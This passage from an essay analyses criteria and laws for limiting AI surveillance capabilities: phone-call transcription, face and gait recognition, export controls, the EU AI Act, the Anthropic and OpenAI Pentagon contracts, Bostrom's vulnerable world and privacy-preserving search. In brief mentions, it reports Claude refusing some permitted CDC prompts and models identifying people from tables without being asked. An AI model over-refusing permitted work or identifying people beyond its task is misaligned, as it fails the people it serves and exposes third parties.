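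people monitored = min(people the state can record, people whose calls it can analyse)

In the earlier example, a country has ten million phone users who each spend ten minutes a day on calls. If the state records every call and has 1,000 people listening eight hours a day, they can cover 48,000 users. Doubling the number of taps wouldn't change that. Transcription and search raise the figure to ten million, about 200 times as many. After that, a second transcription model adds almost nothing. If it halved the word error rate from 10% to 5%, a search for a word would find about 95% of its mentions instead of 90%.

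The verdict on transcription therefore depends on the date. It would have been "delay" when listening required people. In March, Cohere (2026) released a transcription model that topped the English leaderboard, and anyone can download and use it under a permissive licence. Many other open systems already existed, so withholding it would hardly have hindered an agency that wanted to search English calls.

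The date isn't the only thing that matters:

| Situation | What limits phone-call search | Verdict on a better transcription model |
|---|---|---|
| A state with taps and recordings, before good transcription | Listeners | Delay |
| A state with taps but little storage | Storage | Allow |
| A state that taps English calls in 2026 | Officers to follow up, and the law | Allow |
| A state with a minority whose language machines transcribe badly | Transcription | Delay for that language |

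The storage row comes from a real case. An intelligence officer told reporters that before Unit 8200, the Israeli eavesdropping agency, moved to Microsoft's cloud, its servers had room only for the calls of tens of thousands of suspects. Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* describes how almost unlimited storage then let the unit collect and replay the calls of an entire population. The technology that increased the risk at that point was cloud storage, which nobody would put on a list of dangerous AI capabilities. The criterion makes sense here only if it applies to the contract between Microsoft and the unit.

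The languages a system covers matter because speech models don't all cover the same ones. VentureBeat's *Cohere's open-weight ASR model hits 5.4% word error rate* lists the model's 14 languages, which include Arabic and Chinese but not Uyghur or Tibetan. Meta's system narrows this gap by covering more than 1,600 languages, though some of them may still be hard to transcribe over a phone line.

Differential development is about the order in which technologies arrive, so it is not a fault in itself that the verdict changes over time. The bigger problem is that every developer can say its own model makes little difference. If ten companies are about to release similar models, each can point to the other nine, and all ten pass. One could judge the whole group together, but that works only if the companies can coordinate. The criterion also offers little to a developer who arrives late, though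 it could have been useful to the company that was about to release the first good open model.

The table shows the results of applying the four criteria, in their plain wording, to the ten cases. The last column covers new software for each case in December 2026.

| Case | Replaces people who could refuse | Profiles a population | Needs exclusive data | Removes today's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
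| Live captions | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Phone-call search | Delay | Delay | Delay | Allow (wrong) |
| Face unlock | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Protest scan | Delay | Delay | Depends on the photos | Delay |
| Gait clinic | Allow | Allow | Delay (wrong) | Allow |
| Masked marchers | Delay | Delay | Delay | Delay |
| Cancer registry | Delay (wrong) | Delay (wrong) | Delay (wrong) | Allow |
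| Resident files | Delay | Delay | Delay | Allow (wrong) |
| Suspect photo | Delay | Depends on the gallery | Delay | Allow |
| Officer identification | Allow | Depends on the gallery | Allow | Allow |

It is still hard to recognise people in crowd video or by their gait, so better software would remove a limit on scanning the protest or identifying the masked marchers. Free software already handles transcription and record linkage, so delaying the next model wouldn't prevent phone-call search or resident files, though both are as harmful as ever. The two mistakes in the last column therefore count a little unfairly against the criterion.

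### Four features of surveillance systems

A criterion could use a checklist instead of a single question. In *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (2025), Barez, Friend and colleagues name four technical features they think amplify authoritarian power: mass data ingestion, black-box inference (the system can't explain its output), predictive automation and real-time speed. They give examples of each from democracies. Dutch members of parliament learned of SyRI, a secret system that scored people for welfare fraud, only after leaks. Live face recognition at protests can run for months before a court reviews it.

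The list describes the Xinjiang police platform well, but it does much worse on the ten cases:

| Case | Features present |
|---|---|
| Live captions | Black box, real-time speed |
| Phone-call search | Mass data, black box |
| Face unlock | Black box, real-time speed |
| Protest scan | Mass data, black box, real-time speed |
| Gait clinic | Black box |
| Masked marchers | Mass data, black box |
| Cancer registry | Mass data |
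| Resident files | Mass data |
| Suspect photo | Black box, and mass data if the gallery is large enough |
| Officer identification | Black box |

No case has all four features, and every case has at least one. A rule that classified systems with two or more as concentrating power would include captions and face unlock but exclude the resident files. The cancer registry and the resident files look the same on these features, since both can use the same transparent linkage method. Mass data ingestion is the most useful feature for telling the cases apart, and it is close to the population criterion.

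Barez and colleagues offer the list to redirect research, not to classify technologies. They want more work on privacy, explanations that courts can use, and tools such as software that scrambles a face in a photo. They also favour research that lets people run capable models on their own devices, because it takes control away from companies and states. That is a good reason to put such models on a citizen's phone, but the same research frees an intelligence agency from its suppliers.

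### What can a developer do with a criterion for systems?

During training, there is usually no operator or population to judge by these criteria. The DHS vendor that sorts tips uses commercial models that, according to FedScoop, had not been trained on the agency's data. The models' developers never had to make a training decision about immigration enforcement.

The criteria are more useful later, when a company decides whom to serve. After Microsoft cut off some of Unit 8200's services, Human Rights Watch's *Palestine* (2025) reported that rights groups had urged it to suspend any business contributing to abuses by Israeli government bodies. A seller can ask whether its business with a named customer contributes to abuses. But Forethought warns that companies are badly placed to police governments, because government contracts often bar them from keeping any of the data. A company that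 releases a model for anyone to download has no specific customer to assess.

A developer could also train a model to refuse. Forethought wants developers to write rules for how models should behave in government work and train the models to follow them. This could work for an agent that reads its instructions and the files it is working on. It can't work for a plain speech model, which turns sound into text with no information about whether the microphone belongs to a deaf person or a security service. Forethought points out that even with an agent, some misuse becomes visible only across many sessions.

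A developer can still judge some training choices before any system exists, if nearly all the systems that would benefit from an improvement are ones the criterion condemns. Long-range identification looks like the best example, because the operators who film people from towers and drones are mostly governments. A rescue team searching from a drone needs to find a person, but rarely needs to know who it is. The strongest benign use may be identifying police officers from bad footage, since McDonald's site warns that blurry photos won't match. But people at a protest can often get a clear picture by standing closer. Gait recognition that copes with changes of clothing is similar, since clinics don't need it.

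Search tuned to watch lists is a much less clear case, because reducing false alerts like those at the march of 50,000 also spares innocent people. If the police are already scanning crowds, a laboratory that refuses to do this work probably causes more wrongful stops. But if the police have held off because the software raises too many false alerts, the laboratory's refusal may be the only thing keeping them from starting.

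## What lines have lawmakers and AI companies drawn?

If one laboratory refuses to improve watch-list search, the police can buy from someone else. Lawmakers can set rules for a whole market, and companies that sell AI to governments can attach conditions to each sale. Export officials, judges and contract lawyers have to apply these rules, so the exact wording and the exemptions matter a great deal.

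### A list of items or a list of buyers?

In July 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that decides which exports need a licence, proposed two kinds of control on surveillance technology. The first would have added face recognition to the list of controlled items, so that exporters needed a licence to ship it to certain countries, whoever the buyer was. The second would have required a licence to send any listed item to the police or security services of countries that are under a US arms embargo or that the United States regards as sponsors of terrorism.

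BIS explained that the face recognition control was for systems designed for "mass-surveillance and crowd scanning", but those words are missing from the text that exporters would have had to follow. That text covers "facial recognition systems" and software specially designed to match voices, fingerprints or faces "for facial recognition". It exempts detection, authentication, and products that let people into their own devices or buildings. The control would therefore have covered identification of any kind, whether the software scans a crowd or searches for one suspect.

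The law distinguishes verification from identification. It exempts face unlock and rescue drones that find people without naming them, but not scans that identify people at a protest.

The shared embedding causes the same problem here as it did for research funders. BIS wrote that there was "no longer any effective difference" between systems that need a person's permission and systems that work secretly. Its exemption covers software "solely" for detection or authentication, but a program that turns any face into an embedding isn't solely for either. A strict official could therefore demand a licence for software that sorts a family's photos, while a lenient one could exempt a door-entry product that the buyer's engineers then adapt to search a gallery.

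The list would also have missed the masked marchers, because it doesn't mention gait. Nor does it mention transcription or record linkage.

BIS had asked for advice in 2020, and 11 of the 22 respondents wanted controls on users and end uses instead of lists of items. They argued that the items are widespread and have many uses, that a list would cover too much or go out of date, and that broad controls would hold back American companies. Carmakers, for example, were developing face verification to unlock and start cars. Other commenters pointed to governments that used face recognition to follow people's movements and link them to fingerprints and DNA.

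The control on buyers followed much of this advice. It defined a security service as any body with authority to arrest, detain, monitor, search or use force, from a ministry down to a town's police. Private contractors, forensic laboratories and re-education camps also counted, but ambulance, fire and rescue services did not. Officials would have judged each application by whether the sale posed an unacceptable risk of human rights abuses. BIS expected fewer than 200 applications from the whole proposal, so it did not expect to interfere with much ordinary trade.

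A control on buyers can block a sale to a secret police force while allowing a hospital to buy the same product. But this one applied only to items already on the list. US export rules also generally don't cover published software, so a ministry could still have downloaded an open speech model and run it on its own computers.

Neither control seems to have taken effect, but it is less clear whether the government formally abandoned them. A summary of the Commerce Department's 2025 regulatory agenda by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, lists as withdrawn a proposed rule to "add and remove" items controlled for crime-control reasons. That may be the July 2024 proposal, but the summary gives no docket number, and the 2024 proposal would have added face recognition without removing anything. The withdrawn rule could instead be a separate project that grew out of the 2020 request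 for advice, which did ask about removals. The agenda's completed rules include nothing on face recognition.

### What was the software designed for?

The European Union's 2021 regulation on dual-use exports applies even to some items that are not on its control list. These are items specially designed for the covert surveillance of people through data from information and telecommunication systems. An exporter needs a licence if the authorities tell it that such an item may be intended for internal repression or serious human rights violations. Exporters who discover such an intended use through their own checks must report it.

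The test has two steps, the maker's design and the buyer's purpose, and an item must meet both. A package that taps phone lines and searches the transcripts would meet the design step. A speech model that its developers built for captions would not, so officials would not consider what an interior ministry wants it for. Since the ministry can buy the tap from one company and download the speech model from another, the rule may control only the tap. That could still be useful, because few companies make equipment for tapping a national phone network.

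The word "covert" is also hard to apply. Marchers can see the cameras on a police van but not whether software is identifying them. The European Commission's 2024 guidance says that face recognition does not automatically qualify, because it has other uses, but can in some circumstances. Exporters therefore have to assess each product separately.

### Live scans and later searches

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates use inside the EU. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places. "Remote" means the system identifies people without their active involvement, usually from a distance. The Act's definition of biometrics covers behaviour as well as faces, so it includes gait. The ban covers both the protest scan and the identification of the masked marchers if the police do the matching live.

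The ban has three exceptions:

- searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing people;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even then, police may look only for the people they are targeting, and only if national law allows it. They need approval from a court or an independent authority, and in an emergency they must request it within 24 hours. The Act also prohibits decisions that harm a person if they are based only on the system's output. That would rule out treating an apparent match as definitive, a practice ICE officials reportedly described.

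The Act's ban and its stricter rules for high-risk systems do not cover verification, such as face unlock or passport gates that check one traveller against one document.

The Act is much looser on searches of recorded footage. Police who search for a suspect or a convicted person need approval within 48 hours, but they don't need it to first identify a potential suspect from facts directly linked to the offence. That exception covers the suspect photo case, so the Act largely permits it. The Act forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person.

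The difference between live and later searches matters if the police want to stop somebody on the spot, but far less if a government wants to punish people for attending a march. The police could film all 50,000 marchers and run the same software the next morning, when they would have more time to combine several views of each face. They would still need to link the search to an offence, but governments decide what counts as one.

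In March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned events such as Budapest Pride and allowed police to use face recognition to identify people who attended. Attending was punishable by a fine, far below the four-year threshold, so live face recognition there would break the Act's ban. Identifying people from photographs afterwards falls under the looser rule, and the government could argue that attending was itself an offence and so met the requirement for a link to one. The Act also limits each search to what is strictly necessary, and a court might well reject the Hungarian law on that ground. But a rule that relies on criminal law gives weaker protection in a country that criminalises protest.

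The start date for the rules on later searches is also less settled. They are part of the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. The proposal did not change the ban on live scans.

The Act also bans AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of photos from the internet or CCTV. Clearview AI's collection is the obvious target, but the ban applies whoever the customer is, so it could also stop volunteers from using a scraped face search engine to name a police officer. Collecting headshots through public records requests, as for Kyle McDonald's site, would not count as untargeted scraping.

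The Act has nothing comparable for the other skills. Its biometric bans don't cover transcribing calls or merging location data with tax files, though other laws, such as those on wiretaps and data protection, may. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it wouldn't cover an intelligence agency's search of phone calls.

### "Any lawful use"

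Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had contracts with the US Department of Defense (which now calls itself the Department of War) that allowed foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations. The contracts forbade lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the history of the dispute. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow every lawful use. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include the words "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said he would declare it a risk to the military's supply chain, or perhaps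 use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic's chief executive refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) supports AI for lawful foreign intelligence but calls mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He argues that the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can automatically assemble this "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a full picture of everyone's life. He concludes that where such surveillance is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up.

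Amodei is describing the resident files, one of the ten cases. Every step in compiling such a file may be lawful, even though no law specifically authorised the file itself. In a court brief supporting Anthropic's position, two American civil liberties groups describe how much data the Pentagon and other agencies already collect (ACLU and CDT, 2026).

The Pentagon replied that the restriction was unnecessary and that Anthropic had no business imposing it. A spokesman quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* said the department had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans" and that such surveillance was illegal.

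Anthropic's clause would restrict the Pentagon more than "any lawful use" only if some mass surveillance of Americans is legal. Amodei believes some is, and that was the surveillance he was worried about. If the Pentagon disagreed with him only about the law, it could have accepted the clause, because the clause would have banned nothing it considered legal. Its stronger objection seems to have been about control. At the February meeting Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power over" the department.

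That is a serious objection, because a company that can decide what an elected government may do with its software also holds power with few checks. It is strongest where Congress has considered a practice and allowed it. Where Congress has not done so, "any lawful use" in effect means any use that the department's own lawyers consider lawful.

Anthropic's veto was also weaker in practice than one would expect from the argument about it. The California court found that the restriction was purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't enforce it technically or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. The government version of the model recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores, and this safeguard couldn't block anything.

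### What have the courts decided?

On 27 February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. The Pentagon relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results.

In August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had broken the law on supply chain risks. The government had argued that Anthropic might sabotage its own product, but the judge noted that the company had no access to the model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that officials kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic after calling it a danger.

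In September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. The majority thought the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not perform functions the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The same court had said in an earlier order that Anthropic's refusal to authorise mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare prompted the supply-chain risk designation (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026, *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude*).

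Under the majority's reasoning, the mere possibility that a developer will train its models to refuse surveillance work can justify excluding that developer from military work. Refusals can also cause problems in ordinary use. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix this.

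On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

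Neither ruling settles whether the government may use AI to monitor Americans in bulk. EFF's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) points out that the California judge also didn't decide whether a company's limits on the use of its technology are themselves protected speech. EFF, a digital rights group that supported Anthropic in court, thinks Congress should protect people's privacy so that their exposure to surveillance doesn't depend on closed negotiations between the military and a company.

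Anthropic's win in California also did not oblige the Pentagon to keep using Claude, since even that court accepted that the department may choose its own suppliers. Two weeks after the ruling, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the move to other models was nearly complete. Anthropic's restriction therefore kept its own model out of one kind of use, but it could have stopped the surveillance only if other suppliers had imposed the same one.

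### "Intentionally" and "deliberate"

OpenAI published its own agreement with the Pentagon the day after Trump's order. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists mass domestic surveillance among the company's red lines, but the contract it quotes allows use for "all lawful purposes". The surveillance clause forbade "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with" existing law. It was unclear whether monitoring under some internal rules would count as unconstrained, or whether records that anyone could buy would count as private.

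Two days later the parties added that the Pentagon must not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. A second sentence extends the ban to "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with personal data the government has bought. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement.

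The addition closes much of the gap that Amodei described, since the resident files in his example depend on bought data. It is broader than Anthropic's rule in one respect, because it doesn't contain the word "mass". Deliberately monitoring one American without a lawful basis could therefore breach it, and nobody has to decide how many people count as a population.

The qualifiers "intentionally" and "deliberate" are harder to interpret, but there is a good reason for them. An analyst who uses AI to translate intercepted calls from Karachi will eventually hear someone in Chicago, and without a condition about intent, translating that call would break the contract.

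But American agencies have long relied on this distinction to collect a great deal of data. Section 702 of the foreign intelligence law lets them intercept the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. They also "incidentally" collect the messages of Americans communicating with those foreigners, and officials can later search the database for those Americans by name. In March 2013 James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, told a Senate committee that the NSA did "not wittingly" collect data on millions of Americans. Three months later, Snowden's leaks revealed that the NSA was collecting their call records.

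Suppose an army unit buys the location records of two million people near the border to find a few hundred smugglers. It deliberately processes everyone's data, but its lawyers could say it intends to monitor only the smugglers. They could also say that analysing records the government already holds is not surveillance, because American law often defines surveillance as collecting data. The contract's mention of bought data makes both arguments harder, but its opening words, "Consistent with applicable laws", leave room for them.

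The qualifiers also don't cover harm that may be unintended. In its talks with the Pentagon, Anthropic warned that Claude might gather more information about Americans than the user meant it to. Models in the experiment named people from two small tables without being asked to, which suggests that this could happen.

OpenAI responds that it doesn't rely on wording alone. Its models run only in the cloud, on a system where OpenAI operates its own filters, and cleared employees stay involved. OpenAI believes this lets it check independently whether the Pentagon respects its red lines, and it could end the contract if not. This is an advantage over a clause that the supplier can't monitor. But filters work best when a single request looks suspicious, and a request to match two tables of addresses looks much the same whether it is for a payroll or a watch list.

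The company also says its contract refers to surveillance law as it stands today, so a later change in the law would not loosen the terms. The published excerpts support this better for weapons than for surveillance. They cite the Pentagon's weapons directive by date, January 2023, but cite the surveillance laws only by title, and Congress has amended the 1978 foreign intelligence law many times without changing its title.

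Outsiders can check little of this. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. They cover agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) draws on the same lawsuit and reports that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates", though this doesn't show what OpenAI agreed to.

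The exclusion of the NSA is the easiest of OpenAI's terms to check, because an agency either has access or it doesn't. Anthropic also excludes some users. It has cut off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party, which Amodei says cost it several hundred million dollars. But excluding an agency by name doesn't stop another office in the same department from buying the same data.

### How do the rules do on the ten cases?

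The rules use different criteria. The American list covers a skill, identification by face, but exempts some products. The American control on buyers depends on who the user is. The EU's export test depends first on the purpose for which the maker designed the system, and then on the buyer's purpose. The AI Act's ban on live scans depends on the skill, the user, the place and the timing, and its exceptions depend on purpose. Anthropic's restriction depends only on purpose, while OpenAI's also depends on whether the user is an intelligence agency and on the user's state of mind.

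The table shows which cases each rule would forbid or make subject to a licence. It assumes the setting that suits each rule best:

- the American rules are in force, and a company is exporting to a country they cover;
- for the AI Act, the case happens in an EU country;
- for the company terms, the Pentagon is using the model on Americans.

| Case | US list of items | US control on buyers | EU export test | EU AI Act | Company terms |
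|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live captions | No | No | No | No | No |
| Phone-call search | No | Wiretap equipment only | Purpose-built systems only | No | Yes |
| Face unlock | No | No | No | No | No |
| Protest scan | Yes | Yes | Purpose-built systems only | Yes, if live | Yes |
| Gait clinic | No | No | No | No | No |
| Masked marchers | No | No | Purpose-built systems only | Yes, if live | Yes |
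| Cancer registry | No | No | No | No | No |
| Resident files | No | No | Purpose-built systems only | No | Yes |
| Suspect photo | Yes | Yes | No | Allowed with conditions | OpenAI's possibly |
| Officer identification | Yes | No | No | Depends on the gallery | No |

"Any lawful use" has no column because what it allows depends on the country. It would rule out whatever the law already forbids, and under Amodei's reading of American law it would allow the resident files.

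None of the rules covers any of the four harmless cases, whereas several of the earlier criteria would have delayed captions or the cancer registry. This may be because sellers of harmless products help write rules. Carmakers' plans for face verification came up in the American consultation, but dissidents whom foreign police might identify are unlikely to submit comments.

The rules instead miss harmful cases. The American list catches one of the four, and the AI Act catches two if the police work in real time. In that case, the AI Act classifies six of the eight paired cases correctly, the same score as the finer divisions of skills. Both depend on recognising bodies, so they don't cover speech or records.

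Only the company terms get all eight right, because they use the phrase "mass surveillance", or something close to it, which already contains the judgement that the other rules are meant to derive from facts about software. The company terms are also the easiest to avoid or remove, since a customer can switch suppliers and a new owner or contract can drop the clause. The AI Act binds every police force in the EU until lawmakers change it.

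None of these rules restricts research or training. They apply when someone exports a product, signs a contract or monitors a street by camera. A laboratory could comply with all of them and still publish a much better method for recognising people by their gait.

These rules also protect some people far better than others. Unit 8200's phone-call search is still the best documented, and every rule described here would have allowed it. The American control on buyers would not have covered Israel, because it is under no US arms embargo. Cloud storage is not specially designed for surveillance, and the AI Act excludes military systems. Anthropic's and OpenAI's clauses protect Americans, but the callers were Palestinians. Microsoft withdrew some of its services, but only after press reports about the system.

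## Can surveillance capabilities also reduce catastrophic risk?

Lawmakers and companies wrote those rules to limit surveillance. Nick Bostrom put surveillance on his 2002 list of technologies worth speeding up, and he has since argued that humanity might one day need far more of it. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put a ball back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

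Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". An atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Suppose instead that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Governments could try to keep the method secret, but other physicists would rediscover it, and nobody could confiscate every battery and window. The threat of punishment would deter most people, but Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would want to cause mass destruction whatever happened to them. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people.

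According to Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world gets much better at policing, international cooperation or both. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he doesn't claim that it is true.

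### A camera around every neck

If individuals could destroy cities, states would have to watch people closely enough to stop anyone who began preparing an attack. Bostrom describes such a system, the "high-tech panopticon", which Buterin cites as an extreme case of central control. People wear a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name, around their necks, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software interprets the wearer's hand movements, nearby objects and other cues in real time. If something looks suspicious, an officer at a monitoring station watches the feed and can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. The system blurs intimate body parts, and both software and people check on the officers.

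Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world output if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year. The $140 is a threshold, not a forecast. Transcribing 16 hours of audio a day would cost about $12 per person per year at the rate given earlier, a fifth of a cent per hour. Interpreting video from eight billion people would cost far more. The tag already identifies its wearer, so the system would have little need for face recognition except to find people who had taken theirs off.

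False alarms would be a serious problem. If the system wrongly flagged one person in 10,000, it would flag 800,000 innocent people along with the 8,000 dangerous ones, a ratio of 100 to 1. Bostrom thinks the public would probably support locking up innocent people at that ratio after a few major cities had been destroyed.

He warns that better social control could protect despots from rebellion and that an intolerant majority could use it against people with unpopular beliefs. A government could build the system and leave it switched off, but this "turnkey totalitarianism" would be risky even if nobody intended to switch it on. He still finds the idea tempting because an easy weapon might be used within hours or days of its discovery, leaving too little time to build the system then. The paper gives no overall verdict on whether more surveillance would be good.

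The argument also supports only the ability to stop acts that a very large majority strongly condemns (Bostrom's example is more than 99% of the population). Going on a march is not such an act, so even someone who accepts the hypothesis cannot use it to justify scanning protests.

### Trouble at the centre

Buterin's *d/acc* uses Covid to illustrate the risks from central institutions. Research funded by several major governments may have started the pandemic, and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. Buterin would rather spread protection widely. In his imagined pandemic of 2042, people carry pocket air testers, buildings filter their air, and thousands of devices share readings, with cryptography making it hard to use the data for anything else.

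This is a good defence against an engineered virus, but air filters don't stop a nuclear blast, and Bostrom suspects that there may be no technology that protects against nuclear weapons. He and Buterin therefore disagree partly about physics and biology. If dangerous technologies usually have cheap defences, Buterin's approach provides safety without mass surveillance. If one of them doesn't, the 8,000 people remain a threat.

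Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, takes the hypothesis seriously but expects surveillance to increase risk by default, and doubts that any benefit is worth living under Big Brother. As evidence of harm, he points to the Stasi and the KGB. He is surprised, however, at how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and the NSA seem to have done with so much information, though he wrote this before American immigration agents began scanning faces in the street.

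The studies of Chinese cities and counties support Bostrom's forecast better than his own examples do. The studies link surveillance to fewer protests and more political prisoners, whereas the NSA's phone records programme produced very little. This comparison is a little unfair to Bostrom, because nobody has invented "easy nukes" and so surveillance has not been tested against them. But it suggests that governments will use the equipment for other purposes in the meantime.

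### Can surveillance answer one question and nothing else?

Nielsen asks whether people could design a surveillance system that catches catastrophic threats and protects liberties at least as well as today's institutions do. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance". By "provable" he means very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere. He doesn't offer a design, but he finds it encouraging that existing surveillance is so badly designed for this purpose, because that leaves a lot of room for improvement. Agencies usually work with little outside oversight, rarely share the work with bodies that have different motives, and often face no competition.

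The most developed attempt at one is called structured transparency. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) defines it as enforcing rules, set in advance, about who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with it. One of its examples is a bomb-sniffing dog. An officer who opens a bag to look for a bomb also sees the owner's medicine and letters, while a dog reveals only whether it smells explosives. Garfinkel, a member of the same team, said in a 2018 talk that the dog is also easy to hold to account, since the owner can hear whether it barked.

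Computers can do something similar with records. *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits* (Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum) proposed a method for a real type of police search, and *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, 2016) made it faster. In one such search, for the robbers of several banks, the FBI obtained records of about 150,000 phones that had been near three of the banks at the time of the robberies. It found one phone that had been near all three, and the owner was one of the robbers. But the FBI also received the phone numbers of everyone else in the records, and outsiders don't know what it did with them.

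The improved search needs several agencies, each with its own secret key:

1. A repository holds the three lists of phones, with every number encrypted under the keys of all the agencies. This encryption is random, so the same number looks different each time and nobody can compare the lists.
2. The agencies agree on which lists to compare.
3. Each agency in turn strips off its own layer of encryption and adds a layer of a second kind, using a temporary key. The other agencies' layers stay on, so nobody sees a phone number.
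4. Once every agency has done this, only the second kind of encryption is left. It always turns the same number into the same code, so the agencies can look for codes that appear on all three lists.
5. If there are far more matches than expected, any agency can delete its temporary key, and then nobody can read them.
6. Otherwise the agencies use their keys together to decrypt the matches and nothing else.

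The fourth step works because of some simple algebra. The second encryption raises a number *m* to a secret power and keeps the remainder after division by a large prime *p*. With three agencies, the code is

m^(k₁ × k₂ × k₃) mod p

The order of multiplication doesn't matter, so the same phone gets the same code on every list. Turning a code back into a phone number takes all three keys. In a test with 150,000 encrypted records, three computers standing in for the agencies finished in 10.5 minutes.

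### What stops the operator from changing the question?

The method would work just as well on phones near three opposition meetings. The agencies would learn who attended all three, and nothing about anybody else. Large marches could produce thousands of matches, which might alarm one of the agencies, but three small meetings might produce only twenty, which would look like a narrow search.

The main protection is that any key holder can refuse. Suppose there are five, and each has a 10% chance of approving an improper search. If they decide independently, all five will approve only one such search in 100,000. If one president can dismiss all five, the share approved could be close to 10%. Bostrom also wants to require permission from several independent parties, and their independence matters more here than the cryptography.

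Adding key holders also makes the system less reliable. If each of the five wrongly blocks 2% of proper searches, nearly 10% of proper searches fail. That is tolerable for investigating bank robberies but not for a system that has to catch almost every one of 8,000 people. Although Buterin distrusts centralised power, he favours a similar division of control if the world needs to slow AI down. Industrial AI chips could then run only with weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one with no military ties.

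A second protection guards against secret changes to the procedure. Garfinkel describes work by Joshua Kroll on cryptographic proofs that an agency is still following the procedure the public approved, even if the details stay confidential. Such proofs would expose an official who secretly switched the searches from banks to meetings, if the approved procedure specified which places the agencies may search. They wouldn't help if the government changed the procedure openly.

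Courts could also limit such searches. In 1984, US Supreme Court Justice William Brennan imagined a device that detects whether a person is carrying cocaine, and objected that his colleagues had ignored whether police use such techniques randomly or selectively. *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2024) argues that searches of this kind are reasonable only if the authorities run them evenhandedly, and that arrests are reasonable only if the misconduct is serious enough to justify prison. Searching near opposition meetings but not near the governing party's would not be evenhanded.

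All three protections depend on the government accepting a refusal. The phone companies still have the original records in readable form, so a government can bypass the key holders by ordering the companies to hand over the records. Segal and colleagues say that their approach needs public laws that citizens can read and challenge. Trask and colleagues call the tools "morally agnostic" because a malicious designer can use them to enforce a malicious flow of information very precisely. Structured transparency therefore protects people from a rogue official much better than from a rogue government, which is the main worry about power concentration.

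Bostrom's problem is also harder than the FBI's. The FBI knew it was looking for a phone that had been near three places at three times, but a panopticon has to recognise preparations for an attack that may use a method nobody has seen before. The closest it can get to a fixed question is whether someone is doing anything suspicious, which gives most of the power to whoever defines "suspicious".

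### A classification with two entries

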